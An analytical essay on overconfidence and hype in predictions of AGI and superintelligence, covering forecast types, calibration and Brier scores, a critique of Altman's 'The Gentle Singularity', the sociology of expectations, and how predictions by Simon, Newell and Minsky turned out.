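# Overconfidence and Hype in Promises of Transformative AI and Superintelligence

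## What is being promised, and what counts as overconfidence?

Since the 1950s, researchers, company leaders and commentators have predicted that machines would soon match or surpass people at intellectual work. Such predictions now help raise and direct hundreds of billions of dollars. Critics call many of them hype and the people who make them overconfident. Showing that a prediction was wrong is not enough to prove either charge, and the charges are hard to judge partly because the predictions are of very different kinds.

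Four statements from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the range of claims. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, made a claim about capability. On 22 November 2026 he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", and according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he thought that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. Elon Musk offered a date. In September 2025 he thought that AI "smarter than any single human at anything" might exist as soon as the following year, according to Axios' *Shield your eyes*, a guide to the industry's predictions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised a social benefit. He said in July 2025 that everyone would have a personal superintelligence, which would help them reach their goals and even be better friends. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors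 published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, a race between the United States and China leads to human extinction; in the other, caution prevails and people reach an abundant future.

Each of these claims has to be checked against different evidence. Tests of new models can support or weaken Wang's claim within months. Musk's can be checked once the date he gave arrives, if people agree on what "smarter" means. Checking Zuckerberg's would require seeing what people do with a superintelligence once they have one. No one could confirm the extinction ending, because no one would survive it.

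### Three thresholds

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual field. "Transformative AI" refers to effects on the world, while "AGI" and "superintelligence" refer to what a system can do.

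AGI has the least settled meaning of the three terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked, lists eight definitions of AGI and related terms. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of most economically valuable work. Another definition requires the mental versatility of a well-educated adult and divides it into ten domains, so a system can meet it partially. GPT-4 scored 27 percent on that scale and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. The choice of definition can greatly change a forecast. One large survey of AI researchers asked about two milestones that sound nearly alike, machines that outperform people at every task and the full automation of labour, and the median date for the first was 69 years earlier than for the second.

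Even with a definition, a prediction may concern the first system that has the ability, the wide use of such systems, or their visible effects on productivity and employment figures. These can happen many years apart. In American manufacturing, productivity gains followed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months), so the delay may be shorter for AI. Still, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

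The link between AGI and superintelligence usually runs through an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good's paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument gives a reason to expect improvement to feed on itself, but it does not establish how large each step would be or how long it would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI whose own paper on the subject begins by quoting Good, treats the rate at which intelligence would grow through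 such self-improvement as an open problem.

### Forecast, target, conditional and sales promise

A forecast states what the speaker expects to happen, and to be useful it needs an event, a date and a probability. Public forecasts about AI usually lack at least one of these. Musk said that such a system "might" exist "as soon as" the next year. Taken literally, this gives only the earliest date he would not rule out, so almost nothing could prove it false. The headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) uses similar wording for superintelligent AI, which "may arrive as soon as next year". Neither statement gives a probability, so a reader who comes away expecting superintelligence next year has assumed one.

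A target is what an organisation is trying to achieve. Asked in October 2025 when AGI would happen, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and instead offered the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He added that "we may totally fail at this goal", a remark also reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. A company can sensibly adopt a target that it gives a one-in-three chance of meeting, because the target organises work and hiring. If the company misses the target, outsiders can infer little about its judgement unless it also disclosed those odds.

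OpenAI has since reworded the target. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki (2026), described an "internal belief" that by March 2028 "we may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers". This forecast is weaker than the original goal implied. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* read it as a retreat from full autonomy, and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. Three months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported "strong progress" towards an automated researcher by March 2028 that would work "under human supervision", while Fortune (2026) described the goal as a system that could set its own research questions. The date has stayed the same, but descriptions of the target have changed.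 If AI systems do two-fifths of OpenAI's research alongside its staff in March 2028, OpenAI could reasonably say that it had met the June forecast, and a critic could reasonably say that it had missed the original October goal.

A conditional states what would follow if something else were true. "If the trend holds, AI systems will do a month's work unaided by 2028" is a conditional, and so is OpenAI's statement that automated research will enhance human welfare "if it is done responsibly". The speaker may be right about the link and still doubt the condition. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that the result follows if the trend holds, thinks the trend has a 50 percent chance of holding, and gives the result a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50 percent. Anyone who quotes the 90 percent without the condition makes her sound nearly twice as confident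 as she is.

Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that what people did over the next year would have great consequence for the future, and ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes him insisting that "this path is not inevitable". The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026) opened by calling superintelligence "set to arrive" and likely to change humanity's future the next year. That opening left out the role of human choice and applied Wang's timeframe to the technology instead of to people's decisions.

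A sales promise is meant to win customers, investors or permission. Some sales promises are dishonest. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) describes how Baidu cheated on an image-recognition benchmark to get better figures for its marketing, and how Amazon misrepresented in its sales material how police could use its face-recognition software. A sales promise can also be sincere. Altman and Pachocki list among OpenAI's goals to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". This is phrased as a target, but it has no date and no test of what would count as a personal AGI, and OpenAI sells the product it is promising. It is best read as a description of what OpenAI would like people to want from it.

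One sentence can serve several of these purposes. Listeners can usefully ask what the speaker would have to concede if things turned out otherwise. Someone making a sales promise often wouldn't have to concede anything.

### When is a claim hype?

Hype is claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence offered for them and attract attention, money or support. Thais, a data scientist at Columbia University, defines it more strictly, as any claim about an AI system's performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. She defines empirical support as reproducible research that is worded exactly and whose results hold outside the original experiment. For example, she thinks a researcher whose model did well on a multiple-choice test should report that result rather than claim that the model understands language.

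Her standard works well for claims about existing systems, but it is too strict for forecasts. Nobody can run a reproducible experiment on a machine that hasn't been built, so every forecast of AGI would fail, however cautious. It is better to judge a forecast by whether the claim is as strong as the reasons given for it. "This could happen within ten years, and here is the trend that makes me think so" may be proportionate where "this will happen in three" is not.

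On either definition, whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence available when it is made, so a hyped claim may still prove true. Thais thinks language models' proven abilities do not support the claim that they will soon replace human writers, but she grants that it is "entirely" possible they will, because of who holds financial power. In another case, Wang's post of November 2026 relied on an announcement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he and the company's Claude model had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. ETV Bharat reported the problem as solved, while Common Dreams reported the claim as unverified. Anyone who called the matter settled that week went beyond the evidence, whether or not the proof later turned out to be sound.

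### Three kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence is a fault in a person's beliefs, so a salesman who knows better can hype a product without being overconfident, and a researcher can be overconfident in a rash forecast she keeps to herself. Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for three different faults, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates using the example of a ten-question quiz.

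Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. A student who got three answers right but believes he got five has overestimated his score. In predictions about AI, overestimation means expecting more to happen than does, or expecting it to happen sooner.

Overplacement is ranking yourself too high against others, as when a student thinks she got the best score in the class but half the class did better. We can sometimes detect it before anyone knows the result. If five AI companies each gave themselves a 40 percent chance of reaching AGI first, those would add up to 200 percent, so some of the companies would have to be overestimating their chances.

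Overprecision is being surer of an estimate than your record justifies. Researchers test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90 percent sure contains, say, the length of the Nile. In the studies that Moore and Healy cite, such ranges contained the right answer less than half the time. A sceptic who is 95 percent sure that AGI will not arrive before 2060 runs the same risk of overprecision as an enthusiast who is 95 percent sure that it will arrive by 2030.

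The faults need not go together. On hard tasks, Moore and Healy report, people tend to overestimate their own performance and yet to think themselves worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Their explanation requires no vanity. Suppose a student expects a score of 5 before the quiz and afterwards has a rough but unbiased impression of how it went. A sensible estimate mixes the two:

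estimate = w × (prior expectation) + (1 − w) × (impression), with w between 0 and 1.

If w is one half and she got 3 on a hard quiz, her estimate will on average be 4, which is too high. If she got 9 on an easy quiz, it will on average be 7, which is too low. She knows even less about the other students, so her guesses about their scores stay even closer to 5, and she concludes that they did better than her on the hard quiz and worse on the easy one.

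This result comes from quizzes and may not carry over to AI laboratories. If it does, people will overrate their progress on a problem that is harder than they had supposed and underrate progress on one that is easier, without necessarily being boastful or obtuse. Overprecision is more persistent. In the research Moore and Healy reviewed, changing how the question was put made overprecision larger or smaller but never reversed it.

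### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the things to which a well-calibrated person gives a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent happen. Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

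Suppose a person says "90 percent" ten times and is right six times. Each success adds a penalty of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30, so her score, the average penalty, is 0.33. If she had said "60 percent" each time, each success would have added 0.16 and each failure 0.36, for a score of 0.24. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the gap between the 90 percent she claimed and the 60 percent she achieved. Her score is also worse than the 0.25 that a person who knew nothing would get by saying "50 percent" every time.

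Calibration alone has limited value. A forecaster who gives ten events a 60 percent chance is calibrated if six of them happen, but her forecasts don't distinguish those six from the other four. A forecaster who said 90 percent for the six and 10 percent for the four would have a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect.

### What a missed date proves

SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that lists old predictions about AI, quotes Good as saying it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and it lists the prediction as incorrect. If Good meant 55 percent, he thought he had a 45 percent chance of being wrong, and his Brier score would be about 0.30, where lower is better and a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25. If he had said 95 percent, his score would be 0.90. The miss would be a mild embarrassment at 55 percent and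 a serious one at 95, so when a forecaster gives no number, we can't tell how overconfident the forecast was.

Even a failed forecast made with 90 percent confidence is weak evidence of overconfidence. If a hundred well-calibrated people each make one such forecast, about ten will be wrong, and critics will quote those ten. A series of forecasts by the same person is much stronger evidence. If someone's 90 percent claims really came true nine times in ten, and the claims were independent, six or fewer out of ten would come true only about 1.3 percent of the time. But forecasts about AI are seldom independent. Ten predictions that all rest on the same view of how fast models improve can fail together because of one mistake. If four of them fail for that reason, the evidence is closer to that of one miss than four.

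A convincing case for overconfidence therefore needs a complete series of claims, including those forgotten because they were right. Each claim needs a probability and a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. If events repeatedly happen later than the speaker expected, or not at all, the speaker is overestimating. If they repeatedly fall outside the speaker's ranges, whether early or late, the problem is overprecision. Revisions also matter. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Musk's 2025 forecast of "as soon as next year" had become the end of 2027 or 2028 by September 2026. Any honest forecaster might make one such revision on new evidence, but a long string of revisions in the same direction would mean that the forecaster could have anticipated the next one and had not allowed for it.

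No such series exists for AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues observe that AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a record of predicting it, and that good calibration on short, well-specified questions need not extend to long, vague ones. Anyone who wants to measure overconfidence about AGI has to start with smaller promises that have nearer dates, and then argue that the same habits of judgement affect the larger ones.

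## How is a promise of superintelligence constructed?

Most promises of superintelligence combine the same few parts. The speaker extends a measured trend beyond the data and names a threshold ahead that has no agreed test. The speaker then adds a date near enough to matter, suggests that the outcome is inevitable, and describes a benefit or danger so large that it seems to outweigh any doubt. None of these parts is a mistake in itself, but the reasoning goes wrong when people treat evidence for one part as evidence for the rest.

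### The parts

People were extending trends in this way long before computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. He later applied the law to human thought, although he had no figures for it. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025).

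Extending a trend is risky even when the quantity stays the same, because growth without limit and growth towards a ceiling look alike at first. If a quantity y grows exponentially, its growth rate is a constant, k. If it follows an S-curve with a ceiling L, its growth rate is

k × (1 − y/L)

When the ceiling is a hundred times the present level, the S-curve grows only 1 percent more slowly than the exponential. When it is ten times the present level, the S-curve grows 10 percent more slowly, a difference that noisy data could still hide. A trend can therefore fit its past well and still flatten within a few doublings. Guessing the ceiling is no more reliable than extrapolating the trend. Theodore Modis, who has spent years fitting S-curves to technologies, expected internet use to level off at around 72 percent, but Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92 percent and rising.

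*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) collects statements by company leaders and investors that name a threshold for AI or predict when it will be reached. The investor Ian Hogarth has warned of "God-like AI" without giving a test for whether a system qualifies. In September 2024, Sam Altman said that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is March 2030 and five thousand is mid-2038, but giving the estimate in days makes it sound closer than naming either year would.

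Claims of inevitability can be very short. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human and machine intelligence to merge and has called this our "destiny". In 2021, Altman described the coming future as "unstoppable".

The last part is the size of the stakes. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that failing to prevent such deaths would be a form of murder. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. His prediction starts from the moment when powerful AI exists, a condition readers can easily forget. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), a blog post written partway through reading Amodei's essay, quotes the prediction and says the essay has "already blown my mind a few times over".

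A large enough promised benefit can seem worth pursuing even when it is very unlikely. If the benefit is worth a billion times the cost of pursuing it, a one-in-a-million chance still gives an expected benefit of a thousand times the cost, so evidence about the probability hardly matters. The same arithmetic applies to dangers, so a speaker can use it to argue for racing ahead or for stopping, depending on which outcome they mention. Amodei does mention both in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he says he thinks most people underestimate how good AI could be and also how bad.

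### "The Gentle Singularity", step by step

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), an essay published on Altman's blog in June 2025, contains every part of the construction. It begins: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, so the phrase suggests an exact point. Altman doesn't define that point, so no measurement could show that humanity has passed it. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) takes it to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and reports a heated debate on social media. Readers who stop at the opening miss a much weaker claim further down, that AI tools now help researchers build better AI. Altman concedes that this is different from a system rewriting its own code unaided, and calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

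Few of his sentences report evidence. He writes that hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT every day, which outsiders can roughly check. He also says scientists have told him they are "two or three times more productive" than before AI, but he gives no names, method or measure of output, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity. His most exact figures are that an average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and 0.000085 gallons of water, which is not evidence about superintelligence.

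The next element is a series of dated extrapolations. Altman writes that 2025 "has seen" agents that do real cognitive work, 2026 "will likely see" systems that can "figure out novel insights", and 2027 "may see" robots that can do tasks in the real world. He sensibly words the later forecasts less confidently, and these dated claims are the easiest part of the essay to hold him to. But he doesn't say how to judge whether they came true. Factory robots were doing tasks in the real world decades before he wrote, so the 2027 forecast, taken literally, was already true, and whether an insight is novel depends on who is judging.

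Altman then turns to feedback loops, where his most important sentences are conditionals. He argues that if AI let people do ten years of research in one year, or even one month, progress would "obviously be quite different". This is true by definition, since ten years of research in one year is progress ten times as fast, and in one month 120 times as fast. He uses almost the same words about robots that could build more robots. Both conclusions depend on whether their conditions will hold, and he gives no probability for either.

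Some evidence bears on how strong the research loop would have to be. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by economists that research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, halves about every 13 years. This is a warning for anyone who expects acceleration, as they argue, but it does not rule acceleration out. Progress depends on productivity multiplied by effort, so increasing effort by about 5.5 percent a year would offset the decline. AI could increase effort much faster than that. Whether it does will depend on how much of research consists of waiting for experiments, equipment and approvals, which extra thinking does little to speed up.

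Altman next describes technological progress as an exponential that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". An exponential looks this way from every point on it, so no point is special, which is hard to reconcile with his opening claim that we have just passed a special one. He also argues that his predictions for 2030 sound less crazy than a description of 2025 would have sounded in 2020. This argument has some force against people who dismissed AI in 2020 and have not asked themselves why they were wrong. But it is a weak reason to believe the predictions, because it leaves out the crazy-sounding predictions that failed.

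Several of his claims could never be checked. He thinks ChatGPT is already more powerful than anyone in history "in some big sense", but it would always be possible to find a sense that makes this true. He writes that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways but are "likely going to be wildly different" in other very important ways, so any outcome would fit at least one of the two statements. He also says the cost of intelligence should "eventually" fall to near the cost of electricity, but he gives no year.

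The benefits also rest on conditions that Altman mentions only briefly. He writes that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", people could in theory have anything else. The first of the two steps he suggests is to solve the alignment problem, which means guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. Nobody knows how to do this. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi objected to Altman's reassurance because he thinks things will go badly by default.

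The essay's checkable claims are that many people use AI, that some find it speeds up their work, and that better agents and robots will probably follow within a few years. These claims are fairly modest, and all of them could be true whether superintelligence is five or fifty years away.

### From Vinge to Suleyman

Altman inherited much of this construction. Fisher and Severini trace it to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, who in 1983 published the first statement that a technological "singularity" was inevitable. He thought the process leading to it could not yet be predicted and was "not important". Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he named three mechanisms: steadily accelerating progress, the kind of intelligence explosion Good had described, and competition, since people would do anything to be the first to build such machines.

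Kurzweil gave Vinge's first mechanism a more careful form. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and flattens, but argues that a new one then takes over and rises more steeply, so the total keeps growing exponentially. This answers the objection about ceilings only if a successor always arrives in time, which the past pattern can't guarantee. Kurzweil extends the pattern back to the Big Bang, and in 2005 he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merger of people and machines around 2045, according to Fortune (2026).

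The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected these arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014) and relied on surveys of experts, from which he concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. Fisher and Severini suspect that the same arguments influenced the survey answers. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters themselves had run, where people who took the singularity seriously were probably common. That is a good reason to distrust the sample, but it doesn't show that Vinge or Kurzweil had shaped the answers, which Fisher and Severini call likely but do not test. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, also distances himself from the singularity movement in *The Coming Wave* (2023). Yet he treats exponential growth as almost a property of technology itself, and so he returns to the idea that its advance is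 inevitable.

Fisher and Severini distinguish a strong version of this view, on which transformation is certain, from a weak version, on which it is likely. They think that anyone who expects AGI (AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks) soon must believe three things: that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history keeps to a stable pattern, and that technology will go on growing exponentially. The strong version does require all three beliefs, but the weak version requires less. Someone who thinks current systems are already fairly close to AGI has to expect only a few more years of progress in one field, and can be agnostic about whether history keeps to a stable pattern.

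### How a promise becomes a requirement

Of Vinge's mechanisms, sociologists have studied the third, competition, most closely. The Dutch researcher Harro van Lente described in 1993 how a technological promise can turn into an obligation. Someone announces what a technology will be able to do. Funders and managers find this plausible enough to put on their agendas, and researchers who want money must then show progress towards it. Rivals have to pursue the technology too, in case somebody else succeeds, and a company that stays out has to explain why. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente developed the idea in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), where they treat expectations as guesses about the future that also attract investment and assign people roles.

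The money spent on AI fits this description. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, explicitly in part to fund AGI research. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that this was the largest private funding round a technology start-up had ever held. Fisher and Severini go further and argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

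But the same process can spread a promise that comes true. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a schedule for the chip industry. Each firm planned on the assumption that its rivals would keep to it, which helped the promise hold for decades. The sociology of expectations explains why people take up a promise, but the explanation applies equally well to sound and empty promises, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

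When five companies spend heavily on superintelligence, an investor can count five endorsements only if each company has judged the technology separately. If four of them are spending because the first one did, the investor has only one endorsement.

### Deep hype

Ordinary hype tends to fade when a product disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves asks why promises of AGI, which he takes to mean a system that can do every intellectual task a human can, have lasted so much longer. He attributes this to "deep hype", a long-running promise to transform civilisation that is so uncertain in so many ways that nobody can check it now. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty, of which three matter most.

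A promise of superintelligence has three parts: a definition, a date and a claim about value. Because researchers disagree about what "general" means, no result clearly counts as failure, whereas people can soon see whether a narrow technology such as insulin works. The date is near enough to justify investing now but too vague to hold the speaker to. As for value, Microsoft and OpenAI have reportedly defined AGI as a system that earns at least $100 billion in profits, a financial test that has little to do with intelligence. Altman has also suggested that AGI could arrive and the world would go on "in mostly the same way".

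In July 2026, Fortune reported that Altman was at last thinking about what comes after superintelligence, though no one had shown that superintelligence existed. The remark looks like a good example of how these promises are constructed. A promoter would need a new goal at that point, but so would someone who sincerely believed he had nearly achieved superintelligence.

Belsunces Gonçalves calls his paper theoretical, and he does not describe a rule for selecting the statements he uses. He used ChatGPT to help find some of them. He sometimes gets their order wrong; for example, he places an open letter of 22 March 2023 six days after a Senate hearing of 16 May. He cites forecasts by Altman, Amodei and two founders of DeepMind as evidence that the date keeps shifting, but differences between their forecasts do not show that any of them postponed a date. He also writes that AGI "is not technically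 feasible", although elsewhere he describes its feasibility as controversial, and he offers no argument to settle the question.

Another difficulty with his theory is that almost anything confirms it. Under it, near dates count as signs of urgency, distant dates as evasion, and both hopeful and fearful statements as ways to keep attention on AGI. To be testable, the theory would have to make a prediction, for example that investors will keep paying after specific dates have passed without the promised result. If they withdrew, AGI would turn out to be ordinary hype that took unusually long to collapse.

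### Mitchell's four fallacies after 2025

A critic who argues that a promise is unlikely to come true has to examine the reasoning behind it. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) described four mistaken assumptions that she thought made AI researchers overconfident. Progress since then has weakened some of her points but not others.

The first assumption is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any advance is a step towards the goal. Mitchell quotes the remark that this is like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. One of her examples is the description of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as a step towards general intelligence. Of her criticisms, this one has weakened the most. Later models of the same kind hold conversations, write software and solve mathematical problems within a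 single system, and GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-domain scale of AGI mentioned earlier. However, a rising score does not show that the same method will reach the top of the scale.

The second is that what people find easy will be easy for machines. Mitchell argued that seeing, talking and walking down a crowded pavement are among the hardest things to automate, and that people don't notice the difficulty because evolution has made them so good at these tasks. Talking is no longer among the hardest, but physical skill still seems to be. Altman conceded in 2025 that robots were "not yet walking the streets", and he expected useful robots to arrive a year after machines with novel insights, which is the order Mitchell's argument suggests.

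The third element is what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics", names that assume the ability in question. McDermott advised a programmer who had labelled part of a program "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and then see whether anyone could be persuaded that it understood anything. This advice still applies as models improve, because it concerns how people describe them. Altman calls what the industry is building "a brain for the world", which implies abilities that a neutral name like "G0034" would not.

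The last assumption is that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body. Mitchell disputed this, drawing on research that closely ties human thought to perception, movement and emotion. Systems without bodies have since gone much further in language, programming and mathematics than this research would have suggested, so her case now looks considerably weaker for desk work. Her evidence came from humans, whose minds developed along with their bodies, and it didn't show that machines must develop the same way. The question is still open for physical work, such as in kitchens and on building sites.

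### The same construction in warnings

Mitchell also aimed her fourth point at people who fear superintelligence, such as Bostrom, who imagined a machine that uses up the Earth to make paperclips. Such warnings share many of the same parts as the promises. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed peer-reviewed papers on the risk that AI escapes human control and destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. They searched two large databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and kept 81 after removing duplicates and marginal papers. At least two of them read each paper.

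Many authors measure AI against humans by its results in games and tests, then generalise from those results to intelligence as a whole. When their argument depends on consciousness or autonomy, they often switch from "AI" to "AGI" or "superintelligence", terms they seldom define. Many give dates or probabilities. One philosopher argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while two other authors think that building on language models could cut the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Some writers have what Bareis and colleagues describe as "almost messianic confidence" that machines will match or surpass the human mind. Almost none discuss the chips, money and institutions such a machine would need. David Thorstad, one of the few who do, points to physical limits and falling research productivity, and asks for extraordinary evidence.

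The review reports its findings as "many" or "a considerable proportion", without counts, so a reader can't tell whether a habit appears in 20 papers or 70. The search terms included "human extinction" and "rogue AI", which guaranteed dramatic material, and the review didn't compare these papers with papers on other threats, such as pandemics. The databases also leave out the blogs and books in which much of the debate takes place. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible outcomes that policymakers should prioritise. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because the danger could be real even if the warnings are badly argued.

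They are also suspicious of numerical forecasts, which they think make authors sound precise and authoritative. This is fair when a figure is given without a method. But promises and warnings can't be scored afterwards if they don't include a probability, so it is better to ask forecasters how they reached their numbers than to ask them to stop giving any.

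## How did promises of human-level AI made before 2012 turn out?

Nobody who predicted human-level AI by a date before 2012 was right. Most of the famous predictions came from a few people in one period, and Marvin Minsky denied making the most extreme of them, though critics often treat the failures as proof that researchers have always oversold AI. The best-known statistical study of past predictions also contains an error that people still repeat.

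### Simon and Newell's predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had prepared the talk with Allen Newell. The two had recently helped build one of the first AI programs. In the published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. A digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

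They had some evidence. Their own program could find proofs in logic, another could learn to tell two letters apart, and a third played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Simon admitted that there were still very few such successes.

None of the four predictions had clearly come true by the end of 1967. Only the chess prediction has a clear date of fulfillment. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts, so the victory took 40 years instead of 10.

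The predictions about mathematics and music are harder to date because Simon and Newell didn't say who would judge them. Mathematicians can disagree about whether a theorem is important, and about whether a program discovered it or only carried out a search that people had designed. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music in 1957, and Simon said a competent judge had told him the results were "aesthetically interesting". On a generous reading, the music prediction had nearly come true when he made it. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) applied a stricter standard, counting only chess as a success and remarking that nobody seemed to listen to the music computers wrote. That was one blogger's impression, and AI systems have improved greatly since.

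The prediction that most theories in psychology would be written as computer programs failed by its deadline, but a looser version came true later. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein examined the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder favoured the new approach. As late as 1969 the centre was running no computer simulations of thought. In 1965–66 its computer was in use for about 83 hours in an average week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Psychologists widely accepted the looser idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s.

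In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That assessment is hard to accept, because the clearest success came thirty years late, and "within ten years" was uninformative if the dates didn't matter. The four misses were not independent, because all the predictions relied on the belief that heuristic search (trial and error guided by rules of thumb) would soon let computers handle the messy problems that people solve by judgement.

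Within months, the mathematician Richard Bellman objected that it was irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining what the words meant. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell responded to his charges that they were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and said that they meant by these words exactly what people mean when they apply them to humans. Bellman also jokingly offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was "Never make negative predictions." The joke has some logic, because one working machine can refute a person who says that machines will never do something, while a person who says that they will can always reply that it hasn't happened yet, unless they named a date, as Simon and Newell did.

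### Famous quotations in context

Simon's other famous prediction was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016) dates it to 1960. Luke Muehlhauser studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funding organisation, and read many of them in their original context. He found that Simon went on to say that people would keep some jobs, and would have their greatest comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unusual problem and serving customers face to face.

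Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. But comparative advantage concerns which jobs are worth giving to machines, and people can keep a comparative advantage in a job even if machines could do all of it. Simon wrote that machines would "technologically" be capable of any human work, while "economically" people would keep some of it. The technological claim had failed by 1980.

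The quotation attributed to Minsky, a founder of the field, is much less reliable. It comes from Brad Darrach's November 1970 article in *Life* magazine about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", which would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later he still maintained that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

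Darrach's other mistakes make these complaints easier to believe. He misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to one historian it could barely get down a straight corridor.

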